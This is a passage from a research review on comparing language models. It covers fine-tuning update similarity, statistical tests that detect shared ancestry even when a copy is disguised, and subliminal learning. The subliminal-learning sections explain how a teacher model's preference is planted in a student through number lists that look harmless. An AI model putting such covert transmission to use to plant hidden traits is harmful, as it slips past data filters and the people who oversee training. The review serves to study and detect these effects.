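The evidence for a barrier is also weak. The reported losses on the path from RIFT to DPO are 3.82, 7.06 and finally 8.64, which is the DPO model's own loss. A steady rise like this is a barrier only if the loss along the path exceeds the interpolation between the losses at the two ends. The loss measures how likely a model is to give the final answer immediately after the question, and it is high for the DPO model because that model tends to write a long solution first.

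### What is left after subtracting the parent?

Updates are much more informative than whole weights, but their cosine similarities also need a baseline. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated SFT with a second seed, the two updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. Interpolating between them raised the loss by 0.004 at the midpoint, so by this test the two runs had reached the same solution.

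The low cosine comes from how LoRA starts. The update is BA, where B is initially zero and A is random. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the first step leaves A as it is and changes B to −ηGAᵀ, so the update becomes

BA = −ηGAᵀA.

The factor AᵀA keeps only the part of G that lies in a few random input directions, which in this experiment meant 32 out of 2,560 for most of the matrices. A second seed gives a different 32, so the two updates would have an expected cosine of about 32/2,560, or 0.01, even with an identical G. The updates' output directions aren't randomly restricted in this way, and the strongest one had a cosine of 0.99 between the two seeds.

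A shared initial A, by contrast, makes updates look more alike, so the 0.97 similarity between objectives is partly due to using one seed. It also reflects the shared data. When Nikolich and colleagues used an online form of GRPO, in which the model learned from its own attempts instead of the fixed solutions, the update's cosine with the SFT update was 0.025.

Full fine-tuning doesn't use the random A, but siblings' updates still overlap more than chance would predict. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, and compared the 16 strongest output directions of each update. Random directions would overlap by 0.02 to 0.04. Updates from different kinds of data overlapped by 0.20 to 0.22, and updates from the same kind of data with different seeds by 0.26 to 0.32.

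Much of the overlap therefore has little to do with what the models learned. All the siblings began with the same activations, and the error signals that shaped their updates passed back through the same weights. Testing whether two siblings learned the same thing requires comparing their overlap with that of siblings trained on something else, and here the difference is 0.04 to 0.12.

Altaf's DPO runs show that comparing whole weights can hide differences between fine-tuning updates. Two runs trained on real preferences, with different seeds and mostly different training pairs, had updates with a cosine of 0.084. A control run used the first run's pairs but swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of them, so it had no overall preference to learn. Its update had a cosine of 0.040 with the first run's and 0.001 with the second's. If each update were half a percent as long as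 the parent's weight vector, update cosines of 0.084 and 0.001 would both give a cosine of 0.99998 between the whole models.

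## Can the weights alone show whether two models have a common parent?

Fine-tuning leaves nearly all of the parent's neurons in their original positions, while nothing in separate training runs makes similar neurons end up in the same positions. Comparing two models' weights should therefore show whether they are related. This is useful because some developers have presented fine-tuned copies of public models as their own work. It also bears on whether separate training runs converge. If they tended to put similar neurons in similar positions, a test based on neuron order would repeatedly identify unrelated models as related.

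### Reordered copies as a baseline

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose null hypothesis is that two models' weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are statistically independent. The test treats only the initial weights as random. The data, its order and every other training choice are part of a fixed procedure A, which turns initial weights θ⁰ into final weights A(θ⁰). Two models with separate random initial weights therefore count as independent even if they trained on the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs.

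To judge whether two models are suspiciously similar, one has to know how similar independent models would be. Training hundreds of extra models to find out would cost far too much, but reordering the neurons of a finished model provides substitutes almost for free. This works under two conditions. The first is that the random initial weights have no preferred order, so a reordered start is exactly as likely as the original one. The second is that training is permutation equivariant, which means that for any reordering π,

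A(π(θ⁰)) = π(A(θ⁰)).

If you swap neurons 1 and 2 before training, you get the same finished model with those two neurons swapped. This holds for plain gradient descent and Adam, because swapping two neurons also swaps their gradients. It would not hold for a method that gave neuron 1 a higher learning rate than neuron 2.

Under these conditions, training was as likely to produce any reordered copy of θ₁ as θ₁ itself. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable. If θ₂ is independent of θ₁, it should be no closer to θ₁ than to the copies. If you make 99 random copies and θ₂ is closer to θ₁ than to any of them, the p-value is 0.01, because this would happen only once in 100 times for independent models. This holds for any measure of similarity, however the other developer trained θ₂.

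### Measuring how well the order agrees

With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also designed a version that needs no copies. For each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between the input weights of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In related models, neuron 1 should pair with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on, whereas every pairing is equally likely if the models are independent.

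They then use Spearman's rank correlation to measure how close the pairing is to the original order:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of neurons and dᵢ is the difference between neuron i's position and its partner's.

If neurons 1 to 5 in a five-neuron layer pair with neurons 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 2, so the rank correlation is r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only five of the 120 possible orders score this high (the original order and the four swaps of neighbours), so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04. If the partners are 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3 instead, the squared differences add up to 9 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 22 and r is −0.1. Of the 120 orders, 73 score at least that high, so the p-value is 0.61.

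Real layers have enough neurons to make the test very sensitive. Each layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008, so r for a random pairing is typically within about 0.01 of zero. If 5% of the neurons kept their positions and the rest were in random order, r would be about 0.05, with a p-value of around one in ten million. One can reorder each layer's neurons without affecting the other layers, so the layers' p-values are independent. Fisher's method combines them by comparing −2 Σ ln p with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per layer.

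### Which relatives does the test find?

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models with the 7B Llama architecture, which form 210 pairs. It detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the software to represent accurately. The p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The table gives some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Related to Llama 2 7B? | p-value from weights | p-value from activations |
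|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA 7B | No | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The test found no sign of common ancestry between Llama 2 and the original LLaMA, although Meta made both. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama. The further training from Llama 2 to Llemma used 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2's own training, but Llemma's neurons are still in recognisably the same order as Llama 2's.

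A rough calculation suggests why the order of neurons lasts so long. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured a cosine of 0.69 between the weights of Llama 2 7B and Code Llama, which are separated by 500 billion tokens of training. A neuron's input weights in these models form a vector of 4,096 numbers. Two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, and even the best of 11,008 random candidates would reach only about 0.06. If a typical neuron still has a cosine near 0.69 with its ancestor, it is very easy to identify, and further training would have to erase nearly all of the inherited weights before the order became undetectable.

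The raw cosine is a less reliable guide to ancestry. Tong and colleagues continued training a small model on computer code, and its cosine with its parent fell to 0.585, below the 0.8 cut-off they used for calling two models related. A model from another seed, then trained on the same code, had a cosine of 0.30 with that parent, although separately drawn weights should give about zero. The likely reason is that the gains in the normalisation layers usually start at 1 in every model, which could produce a cosine of about that size in a model this small. This doesn't affect Zhu and colleagues' test, because reordering identical gains changes nothing.

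Comparing outputs can also mislead. Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the unrelated Amber than to those of its own descendant, Code Llama. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the tokens to which models gave the highest probability after 250 factual prompts. Models of different sizes trained on identical data shared more of these tokens (0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1) than fine-tuned models shared with their parents (0.39). Each average covers only three pairs, and the fine-tuned models had all been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which probably made their outputs less similar to their parents'. Still, high output similarity doesn't prove ancestry. A developer who knows the order of its own training data can test for ancestry without comparing weights, using the exact tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which look for traces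 of that order in another model.

Zhu and colleagues' test doesn't show how two models are related, because a parent and its child give the same kind of result as two children of one parent.

### Looking past a disguise

Someone can try to hide a model's origin by shuffling its neurons or rotating its residual stream, neither of which changes its outputs. Zhu and colleagues disguised a copy of Llama 2 this way, and their first test did not detect that it was related to the original (p = 0.52).

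Their second test uses gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron multiplies two signals, usually called "gate" and "up". Anyone who disguises a model by moving a neuron's gate signal to position 500 has to move its up signal there too, or the outputs will change. The test has four steps.

1. Run both models on the same text and record every neuron's gate and up signals.
2. Pair the neurons of the two models by their gate signals.
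3. Pair them again, from scratch, by their up signals.
4. Compute Spearman's correlation between the two pairings.

For a disguised copy, the two pairings agree because both find the same displaced partners. The second test gave a value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for the disguised Llama 2 and for all 69 related pairs. For the 141 independent pairs, its values were spread nearly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be, though Zhu and colleagues have not proved that this always holds.

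They also tried to undo the disguise by fitting a rotation between two models' weights or activations. This didn't work as an ancestry test, because the fit also found rotations that aligned independent models.

The second test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, even if the layers have different widths. Meta made the smaller Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which means removing parts of it, and then training what was left. Zhu and colleagues matched all 28 layers of the 3B model to layers of the 8B model. The 8B model's four unmatched layers were 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta apparently dropped every sixth layer from 11 to 29. Pruning also reduced the number of neurons per layer from 14,336 to 8,192, and the remaining neurons seem to come from all over the original layer.

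The test traced 13 of the 1B model's 16 layers to layers of the 8B model. Layers 7 to 11 came from layers 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 of the 8B model. If this spacing of three layers continued, the three untraced layers came from layers 24, 27 and 30, and later training changed them too much for the test to match them.

One can also compare properties that reordering doesn't affect in the first place. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, used the eigenvalues of WᵀW for each weight matrix W. With the eigenvalues in ascending order, λ₁ to λₙ, they summarise the shape of the upper half (k = n/2) as

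α = 1 + k / Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ ln(λₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ / λₙ₋ₖ).

Reordering or rotating W leaves its eigenvalues unchanged, and rescaling W leaves their ratios unchanged. In their example, α was about 2.85 for both Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, a fine-tuned version of it, and clearly different for Llama 2. However, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 also differ in data and training recipe, so the comparison doesn't show whether α would distinguish two models that differed only in their seeds, and it might well not. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports that another method based on weight matrices correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs.

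### What do the unrelated pairs show?

The first test's lack of false alarms on unrelated pairs follows mathematically from the random start and permutation equivariance, so it is not evidence about whether the models learned the same thing. Two separately trained models could have exactly the same neurons, and the test would still treat them as independent as long as the neurons were in unrelated orders. The result therefore rules out agreement in the order of the neurons, but the neurons could still agree once they are matched.

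The second test is more informative because it doesn't depend on the neurons' original order. If many neurons in one model had real counterparts in the other, the gate and up pairings should both match them, and the test would be positive even without a common parent.

A network can end up with another's neurons just by learning the same function, as an experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows. To simulate an attempt to evade the test, they separately retrained each of the 32 feed-forward layers of Vicuna, which descends from Llama 2. They gave each layer its own new random weights and twice as many neurons, then trained it to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs. The neurons of every retrained layer still matched those of the corresponding Llama 2 layer, with p-values from about 10⁻²⁶ down to 10⁻⁶¹⁴.

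The separately trained language models showed no such agreement. If both pairings found the true counterparts of 1% of the neurons in each of 32 layers, and were otherwise random, the combined value would usually be below 0.001. The even spread of values therefore suggests that this method could find same-depth counterparts for very few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found a small share of universal neurons in GPT-2 models, but they accepted matches in any layer, and their models were all trained on the same data.

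The 141 pairs also amount to fewer than 141 independent comparisons, because pairs from the same two family trees give related results. The 21 models belong to six trees, so there are only 15 combinations of separately trained ancestors.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the 7B OLMo architecture on the same dataset, with different initial weights and data orders. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the second test gave values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. They report this as a success because none of the values is low enough to suggest common ancestry. The steady fall could mean that the models were slowly developing matching neurons, but four values from one pair could easily fall by chance. Continuing the two runs would show which explanation is right, because 18 billion tokens is very little training for models of this size.

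### Does the random start leave a trace?

Two papers by overlapping teams, *SeedPrints* and *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026), look for traces of the initial weights in a model's responses to random input. Even before training, a transformer predicts some tokens more often than others, and which ones depends on the seed. With one seed, an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token, out of about 50,000, for 10% of random sequences. With another seed, its most common prediction was a different token, which it gave for about 6%. The effect was far weaker in a small Llama-style model, which gave its most common prediction less than 0.1% of the time.

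Li and colleagues trace this bias to the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers. ReLU never gives a negative output, so each neuron adds, on average, a positive multiple of its output vector to the stream. These contributions sum to a vector whose direction depends on the random weights but hardly on the input. They prove that, for a simplified ReLU layer, the outputs for two unrelated inputs have an expected cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32. With a function symmetric around zero, the expected similarity is 0.

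Attention then strengthens the effect. An untrained head averages over the tokens almost evenly, which preserves what their vectors have in common and cancels out much of the rest. For a sequence of T tokens, the expected cosine rises to

T / (T + π − 1),

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. The tokens whose unembedding vectors happen to lie near the shared direction become the favourites.

Training changes the predictions almost completely, so both papers use a statistical test to look for what remains. They feed two models the same random vectors and find the entries of the final layer's output that are extreme on average in both. For each of these entries, they compute the rank correlation between the two models' values across the inputs. They then test whether these correlations are higher than those between two sets of random numbers.

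Tong and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.006 between a trained model's token preferences and those it had before training. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone typically shifts a single correlation by about 0.007, so one token or entry is not enough to detect an effect this small. Averaging over 50 roughly independent correlations reduces the error to about 0.001, which is small enough to detect it.

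The main experiments used four 12-layer Llama-style models, each with a different seed. The models were all trained on the same web text, about 10 billion tokens, in the same order. The table gives the p-values for four pairs of each kind.

| Models compared | p-values |
|---|---|
| Two models with different seeds | 0.36, 0.68, 0.36, 0.43 |
| A model before and after training | 2 × 10⁻⁸, 7 × 10⁻⁶, 6 × 10⁻⁴, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
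| An untrained model and a trained one from another seed | 0.39, 0.04, 0.43, 0.39 |

The test thus linked every trained model to its own random initialization and, at the 0.01 threshold, to no other. It could distinguish models trained from different seeds even when they saw the same data in the same order.

Both papers also report results for models with 7 billion weights, but they compare fine-tuned descendants with the finished Llama 2, not with its random initial weights. These tests therefore detect inheritance from the whole of pretraining. The p-value was about 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna after 370 million further tokens, 0.0005 for a medical model after 48 billion, and 0.002 for Code Llama after 500 billion. Neuron order is a much stronger sign of ancestry, since Zhu and colleagues' test gave Code Llama a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *SeedPrints*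 (Tong et al.), the trace of the random start also remains detectable during large-scale pretraining.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* does not independently confirm *SeedPrints*, because its p-values are the same as those *SeedPrints* had already reported for the final layer. It does add an explanation of where the bias comes from. The two papers also describe the method differently. *SeedPrints* describes selecting the entries with the lowest average values, while the later paper describes selecting the highest, and the two procedures are unlikely to give identical p-values.

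A correlation of 0.006 is compatible with almost any amount of convergence in what the models learned. Differences between seeds can be easier to see in the text models write. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found that models trained on exactly the same data can still be distinguished by their text, and that a different random seed can be enough to make them distinguishable.

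## How much of the likeness comes from the initialisation and how much from the data?

Two models fine-tuned from one parent share an entire pretraining run. Models pretrained separately can still share their initial random weights, the order in which they saw the data, or just the corpus, so common ancestry is a matter of degree. Measuring how much each of these factors contributes to the likeness requires comparing models that differ in only one of them.

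### Ten runs of the same model

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine training runs to each of five Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, so each size now has ten. Every run trained on the Pile for 143,000 steps and left 154 public checkpoints. A new seed changed both the initial weights and the data order. It also changed the training sequences themselves, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length.

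The runs learned similar things at similar times. For seven linguistic tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and names, van der Wal and colleagues trained probes (small classifiers) on each model's activations. The probes' scores rose between roughly steps 1,000 and 10,000 regardless of the seed. They conclude that the models' representations stay similar across seeds, but the probe scores can't establish this, because each model had its own probe and the scores could match even if the models stored the same information along quite different directions. The paper also measures angles between subspaces, but only between successive checkpoints of one run. The similar timing may also be partly due to the training recipe, since all runs of a given size followed the same learning-rate schedule.

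The models differed more in their answers than in their probe scores. Cohen's kappa measures how often two models choose the same answer, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. On multiple-choice science questions, it peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement were 25%, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions, including those both got right. The early peak probably reflects a shared bias, because the models could barely answer the questions yet and may all have favoured the same wrong options.

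These runs can't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order, since each seed changed both. The release therefore includes six more models with 160 million weights, three intended to vary only the data order and three only the initial weights. But the second three turned out to share the original's initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo discovered this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by comparing the models' early checkpoints with the original's. At step 0, the random matrices were about √2 times their own length away from the original's, as expected for perpendicular matrices of equal length. At step 1, they were identical to the original's, so something had overwritten them.

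This affects anyone who relied on those models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the separated 160M runs to study how the influence of different kinds of text changes during training, and suggests that data order may matter somewhat more than initialisation. If it used the released models, the runs it compared to measure the effect of initialisation all had the same initialisation.

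### Varying the corpus

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) varied the data itself. They trained models of the OLMo design in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 corpora with three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. Each seed again sets both the initial weights and the data order, but models with the same seed and size start from the same weights even if their corpora differ.

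They wanted to predict which corpus would produce the best large model from experiments on small ones, so they compared benchmark scores rather than internals. For some corpora, the three largest models' accuracy had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points on most tasks. The suite would be well suited to testing directly how much activation geometry or features depend on the corpus. But many of the 25 corpora are filtered versions or mixtures of others, and several draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so they are not entirely distinct.

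### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle and colleagues (2020) found a way to vary shared ancestry continuously. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats their experiment with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100:

1. Train one network up to some epoch k (an epoch is one pass through the data).
2. Make several copies of it.
3. Train each copy to the end with its own data order.
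4. Measure the loss along the straight line between the finished copies.

The barrier falls as k increases and becomes negligible long before training ends. Sharing a short stretch of training therefore does much more to make the weights compatible than sharing only a random start (k = 0).

Ordinary training introduces new randomness at every step, so the experiment can't show how small a difference is enough to separate the copies. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed that randomness in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network, added a little noise to one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight sent the copies to solutions with a barrier between them. The same change made later did not, though a large enough disturbance could still separate copies when ordinary training noise would not. Wider and shallower networks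 were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more gradually at the start.

Kwok and colleagues found that when transformers were fine-tuned, pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, which fits the low barriers between many models fine-tuned from the same parent. More pretraining didn't always help, and in some cases it made language models less stable. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) names width and training time as factors that may make straight-line connections more likely in modern language models. Neither result shows how much pretraining two copies of a language model must share to end up with a low barrier between them.

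Shared training is also easy to overlook when judging whether models are independent. According to *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025), a 2018 paper reported a low-loss path between two ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, but both came from the same pretrained parent.

### An accidental butterfly effect in Pythia

The faulty PolyPythias models provide some evidence about transformer pretraining. They had the same initial weights and data order as the original Pythia-160M, so they should have turned out nearly identical to it. But by the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained on the data in a different order.

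Tang and colleagues traced the difference to Adam's running averages of past gradients. The software had apparently computed the first gradient with the new random weights, then restored the original weights but kept the averages. For one set of weights where they could calculate the effect exactly, the predicted update had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the real one. A single step's difference in the averages, perhaps helped by rounding errors, was enough to make the runs diverge.

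They also retrained Pythia-160M with the original seeds and software version, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32. Changing the number of GPUs changes the order in which the software adds up gradients, and therefore the rounding. In the preference-transfer experiments described below, the new model and the original behaved like two models that shared only their initial weights. So two runs with the same seed repeat each other only if everything else, including the arithmetic, is also the same.

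These comparisons measured distances and behaviour instead of loss barriers. They show that the runs diverged, but not whether the finished models lie in separate low-loss regions or would match after rearrangement.

### What do the start and the data order leave in a model's text?

Suzuki and colleagues separated the effects of initialisation and data on what models write. They trained models with 1 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens and had each continue the same web-page openings. They then measured how often a classifier could identify which of three models had written a text. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

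A transformer classifier was right 46.1% of the time when both the initial weights and the data order differed, and 39.9% when only the initial weights differed. A simpler classifier, which only counted word pieces, scored 44.5% and 38.0%. It did about as well when only the data order differed as when both did, so data order seems to affect word frequencies more than the initial weights do.

Both effects are small compared with those of the corpus and other design choices. Given texts from six public model families with about 7 billion weights each, the transformer classifier identified the family correctly 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Those families also differ in architecture and recipe, so this result can't be attributed to the data alone.

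The traces also faded during runs of 1 trillion tokens, as models that differed in initial weights or in data order became harder to tell apart. Their outputs converged, as one would expect of any models that get better at imitating the same text, but this leaves open whether their internals converged too. Fine-tuning didn't remove the traces. Three copies of one parent, fine-tuned on the same instructions in different orders, could be told apart 40.3% of the time.

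### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2026, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept 10,000 completions that contained only properly formatted numbers. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on these completions, and a control student on numbers from a teacher with no instruction.

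When asked for its favourite animal, the first student often named the teacher's. The effect was larger for politicians. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on control numbers and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that loved Trump.

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the fact that teacher and student begin from the same weights. Their argument concerns a single small training step and uses the same approximation that explains why siblings can be averaged. If u is the small update that gave the teacher its preference, the teacher's output score for input x is about f(x; θ) + g(x)·u, where g(x) is the gradient at the shared starting weights θ. If the student takes one step at learning rate η to reduce half the squared difference between its own score and the teacher's, its weights change by

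v = η (g(x)·u) g(x).

The dot product of the student's update with the teacher's is therefore

v·u = η (g(x)·u)²,

which can't be negative. Whatever x is, even a list of numbers, the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move towards or away from it at all. If the teacher's own update was a small step towards liking dogs, the student's step makes it like dogs more as well, or at least not less.

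For a student with different starting weights, let g′(x) be its gradient and e the teacher's score minus its own. Then v·u = ηe(g′(x)·u), which can be positive or negative. That would explain why Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with separate initialisations.

The theorem covers one small step towards the teacher's exact scores, whereas real students take many steps on a filtered sample of the teacher's text. So a shared start doesn't guarantee a visible effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B, although the teacher and student were copies of the same model. In Qwen2.5-7B, students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did.

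### Does transfer need a common start?

"Initialisation" has two meanings in this literature. In Cloud and colleagues' theorem, it means the weights from which teacher and student start fine-tuning, in practice those of a common parent. Tang and colleagues asked about the random weights before pretraining. Two of their models could start from the same random weights and still have different weights throughout by the time fine-tuning began, so the theorem wouldn't apply to them.

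They fine-tuned Pythia-160M teachers on 50 prompts such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with one animal, and trained students on the teachers' number lists. They measured a student's preference as its average probability for the animal's name after 50 other prompts. To vary the initial weights, they retrained the model from two new random starts, keeping the original data order. For OLMo, they used *DataDecide* models with about 1 billion weights, trained on three of the corpora.

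Transfer between different models might occur only with some teachers and training settings, so an average could hide it. They therefore tried ten teachers and 30 to 56 student recipes for most pairs of models. For each recipe, they also trained a control student on numbers from the untuned version of the teacher's model. They counted a run as an exceedance if its student gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair and animal, whichever recipe the control used.

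Some runs will pass this test by luck. To estimate how many, they picked at random one student trained with each recipe to call the control and recounted the exceedances, repeating this 20,000 times. The third column of the table gives the share that only 5% of these reshuffled counts exceeded. The last column covers only runs that passed the test, so it doesn't give the typical effect of training.

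| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Chance threshold | Median gain among those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 4.3% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights only | 47% | 3.2% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 4.4% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 2.2% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 5.9% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights only | 37% | 4.8% | 2.1 |
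| OLMo: corpus only | 48% | 5.8% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 4.8% | 2.5 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 4.2% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 4.1% | 2.5 |

Every row is far above its threshold, so neither a common random start nor a common data order is necessary. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M can't share initial weights because their matrices have different sizes, yet preferences passed between them in both directions.

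Sharing initial weights helped in Pythia. The rows for data order and for neither aren't quite comparable, because runs in the "neither" row had to beat 56 controls instead of 30. Average gains for the dog preference with matching recipes give a fairer comparison. Models that shared initial weights gained 7.8 points more than those that shared data order, and about 7 points more than those that shared neither. Sharing data order made no detectable difference. Using the same model gave a further 38 points, so a common random start accounts for only about a sixth of the advantage that identical models have over unrelated ones, and the rest depends on having the same trained weights.

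In OLMo, sharing the corpus seems to have helped at least as much as sharing the initialisation (48% against 37%), but the differences among the three mismatched conditions weren't statistically significant. All three corpora also include text from Common Crawl, and this overlap may make a change of corpus look less important than it is.

The Pythia result for initial weights also comes from a single random initialisation, even though it covers 12,120 students. All 12 pairs of models in that row are drawn from four models that share that initialisation. Another one might leave a stronger or weaker trace.

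The smallest gains also need care because fine-tuning taught the teachers to stop early. In a sample of unfiltered output, a typical dog teacher wrote about 1.9 numbers per list, whereas the untuned model wrote 12.8. Students and controls therefore trained on lists that differed in length as well as content. The difference in length can't explain the large effects within one model, which mostly survived in Pythia when the researchers restored the usual lengths, but it might contribute to a median gain of 0.8 points. Where transfer between models was large enough to check, only the teacher's animal gained noticeably, so the effect was specific in those cases.

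### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

Tang and colleagues tried a second form of training, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. After this training, every student in the main Pythia comparison had more of the preference than its control, and those that shared the teacher's parent had no consistent advantage.

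A teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, and the student can copy that directly, even if the two models' internals are not alike. The transfer of the preference is therefore not strong evidence that a common start is irrelevant.

A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers restricted the training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed 43 spellings of animal names from the comparison. Transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared. Transfer within Pythia-160M fell sharply but didn't vanish, as expected if identical models have an additional route through their shared weights. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the remaining tokens may have been related to bears.

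### Is transfer a measure of internal likeness?

Subliminal learning lacks the symmetry that a measure of likeness should have. Swapping teacher and student often changed the strength of transfer a great deal, even between models of the same size and architecture.

Identical models also don't always transfer well. When Tang and colleagues made the teacher and student from the same Pythia checkpoint, transfer was weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, although even the early teachers had learned their preference almost perfectly. They then paired different checkpoints from the same run. The product of one number for the teacher checkpoint and one for the student checkpoint, corrected for how close the two were in training, explained 95 to 98% of the variation in transfer. So transfer depends heavily on how well the teacher transmits and how well the student absorbs, and weak transfer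 between two models needn't mean they are very different inside.

A positive result between separately trained models is more interesting, but its meaning depends on what in the data carries the preference. The researchers generated new lists at random using the frequencies of the first numbers in a teacher's lists, which removed any pattern in the order of the numbers. Within the same model, these lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo.

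Number frequencies might carry a love of dogs if fine-tuning raises the score of "dog" by pushing the residual stream in a certain direction, and the unembedding vector for 347 happens to point partly the same way. The teacher then writes 347 more often. A student that learns to do the same pushes its own residual stream towards 347, which also raises the score of "dog". A teacher and student from the same parent model have the same vectors for both tokens. For this to work between separately trained models, "dog" and 347 would have to be linked in a similar way in both. That would be a very slight form of shared structure, which could exist entirely in the output matrix, and it would not show whether the models had the same neurons, heads or circuits.

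Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested related ideas in Qwen2.5-7B, always with teacher and student from the same checkpoint. In one test using 30 colours, they measured how training on numbers from a teacher that loved one colour changed the student's preference for each of the others. If two preferences shifted the teacher's number probabilities in similar ways, training on one tended to raise the other, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72 across 12 settings. But they found little support for the simplest version of the explanation involving 347. A score that combined these shifts with how strongly a love for each number made the model name each colour had correlations of only −0.04 to 0.29. They did better by adding the change that a preference caused in the teacher's activations to the student's activations. The effect on the student's answers had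 a correlation of 0.35 to 0.81 with the effect of training. The signal therefore seems to involve the model's internal directions as well as individual output tokens.

van der Weijden and colleagues found that a simple classifier could barely tell number lists written by a panda-loving Qwen2.5-7B from control lists, with a score of 0.53 where 0.50 is chance. They conclude that no particular number carries the preference. The result is compatible with a small shift in frequencies, though, since a difference too faint to identify in one list can still add up over 10,000.

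Tang and colleagues tested the randomly filled lists within single runs, including between checkpoints, but not between models with different random starts. That test would tell us the most about separately trained models. If the randomly filled lists worked there too, the shared structure would probably be a set of loose associations between tokens. If only the original lists worked, the models would have to be responding similarly to longer patterns, which would be harder to explain unless they processed sequences in somewhat similar ways.

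One result suggests a common pattern across model families. A student's preference for an answer related to its teacher's favourite often rose more than its preference for the favourite itself, so training on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". Zhao and Zhong sorted cities, animals and colours into six groups each and measured how strongly each group affected the others in models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. The median correlation between two models' patterns was 0.72 for cities, 0.46 for animals and 0.59 for colours. These models don't share a parent, so inheritance can't explain the agreement. But the strongest effects were within groups, and any model that has learned that emerald is a kind of green could show such effects, whatever its initial weights and however it stores the fact.
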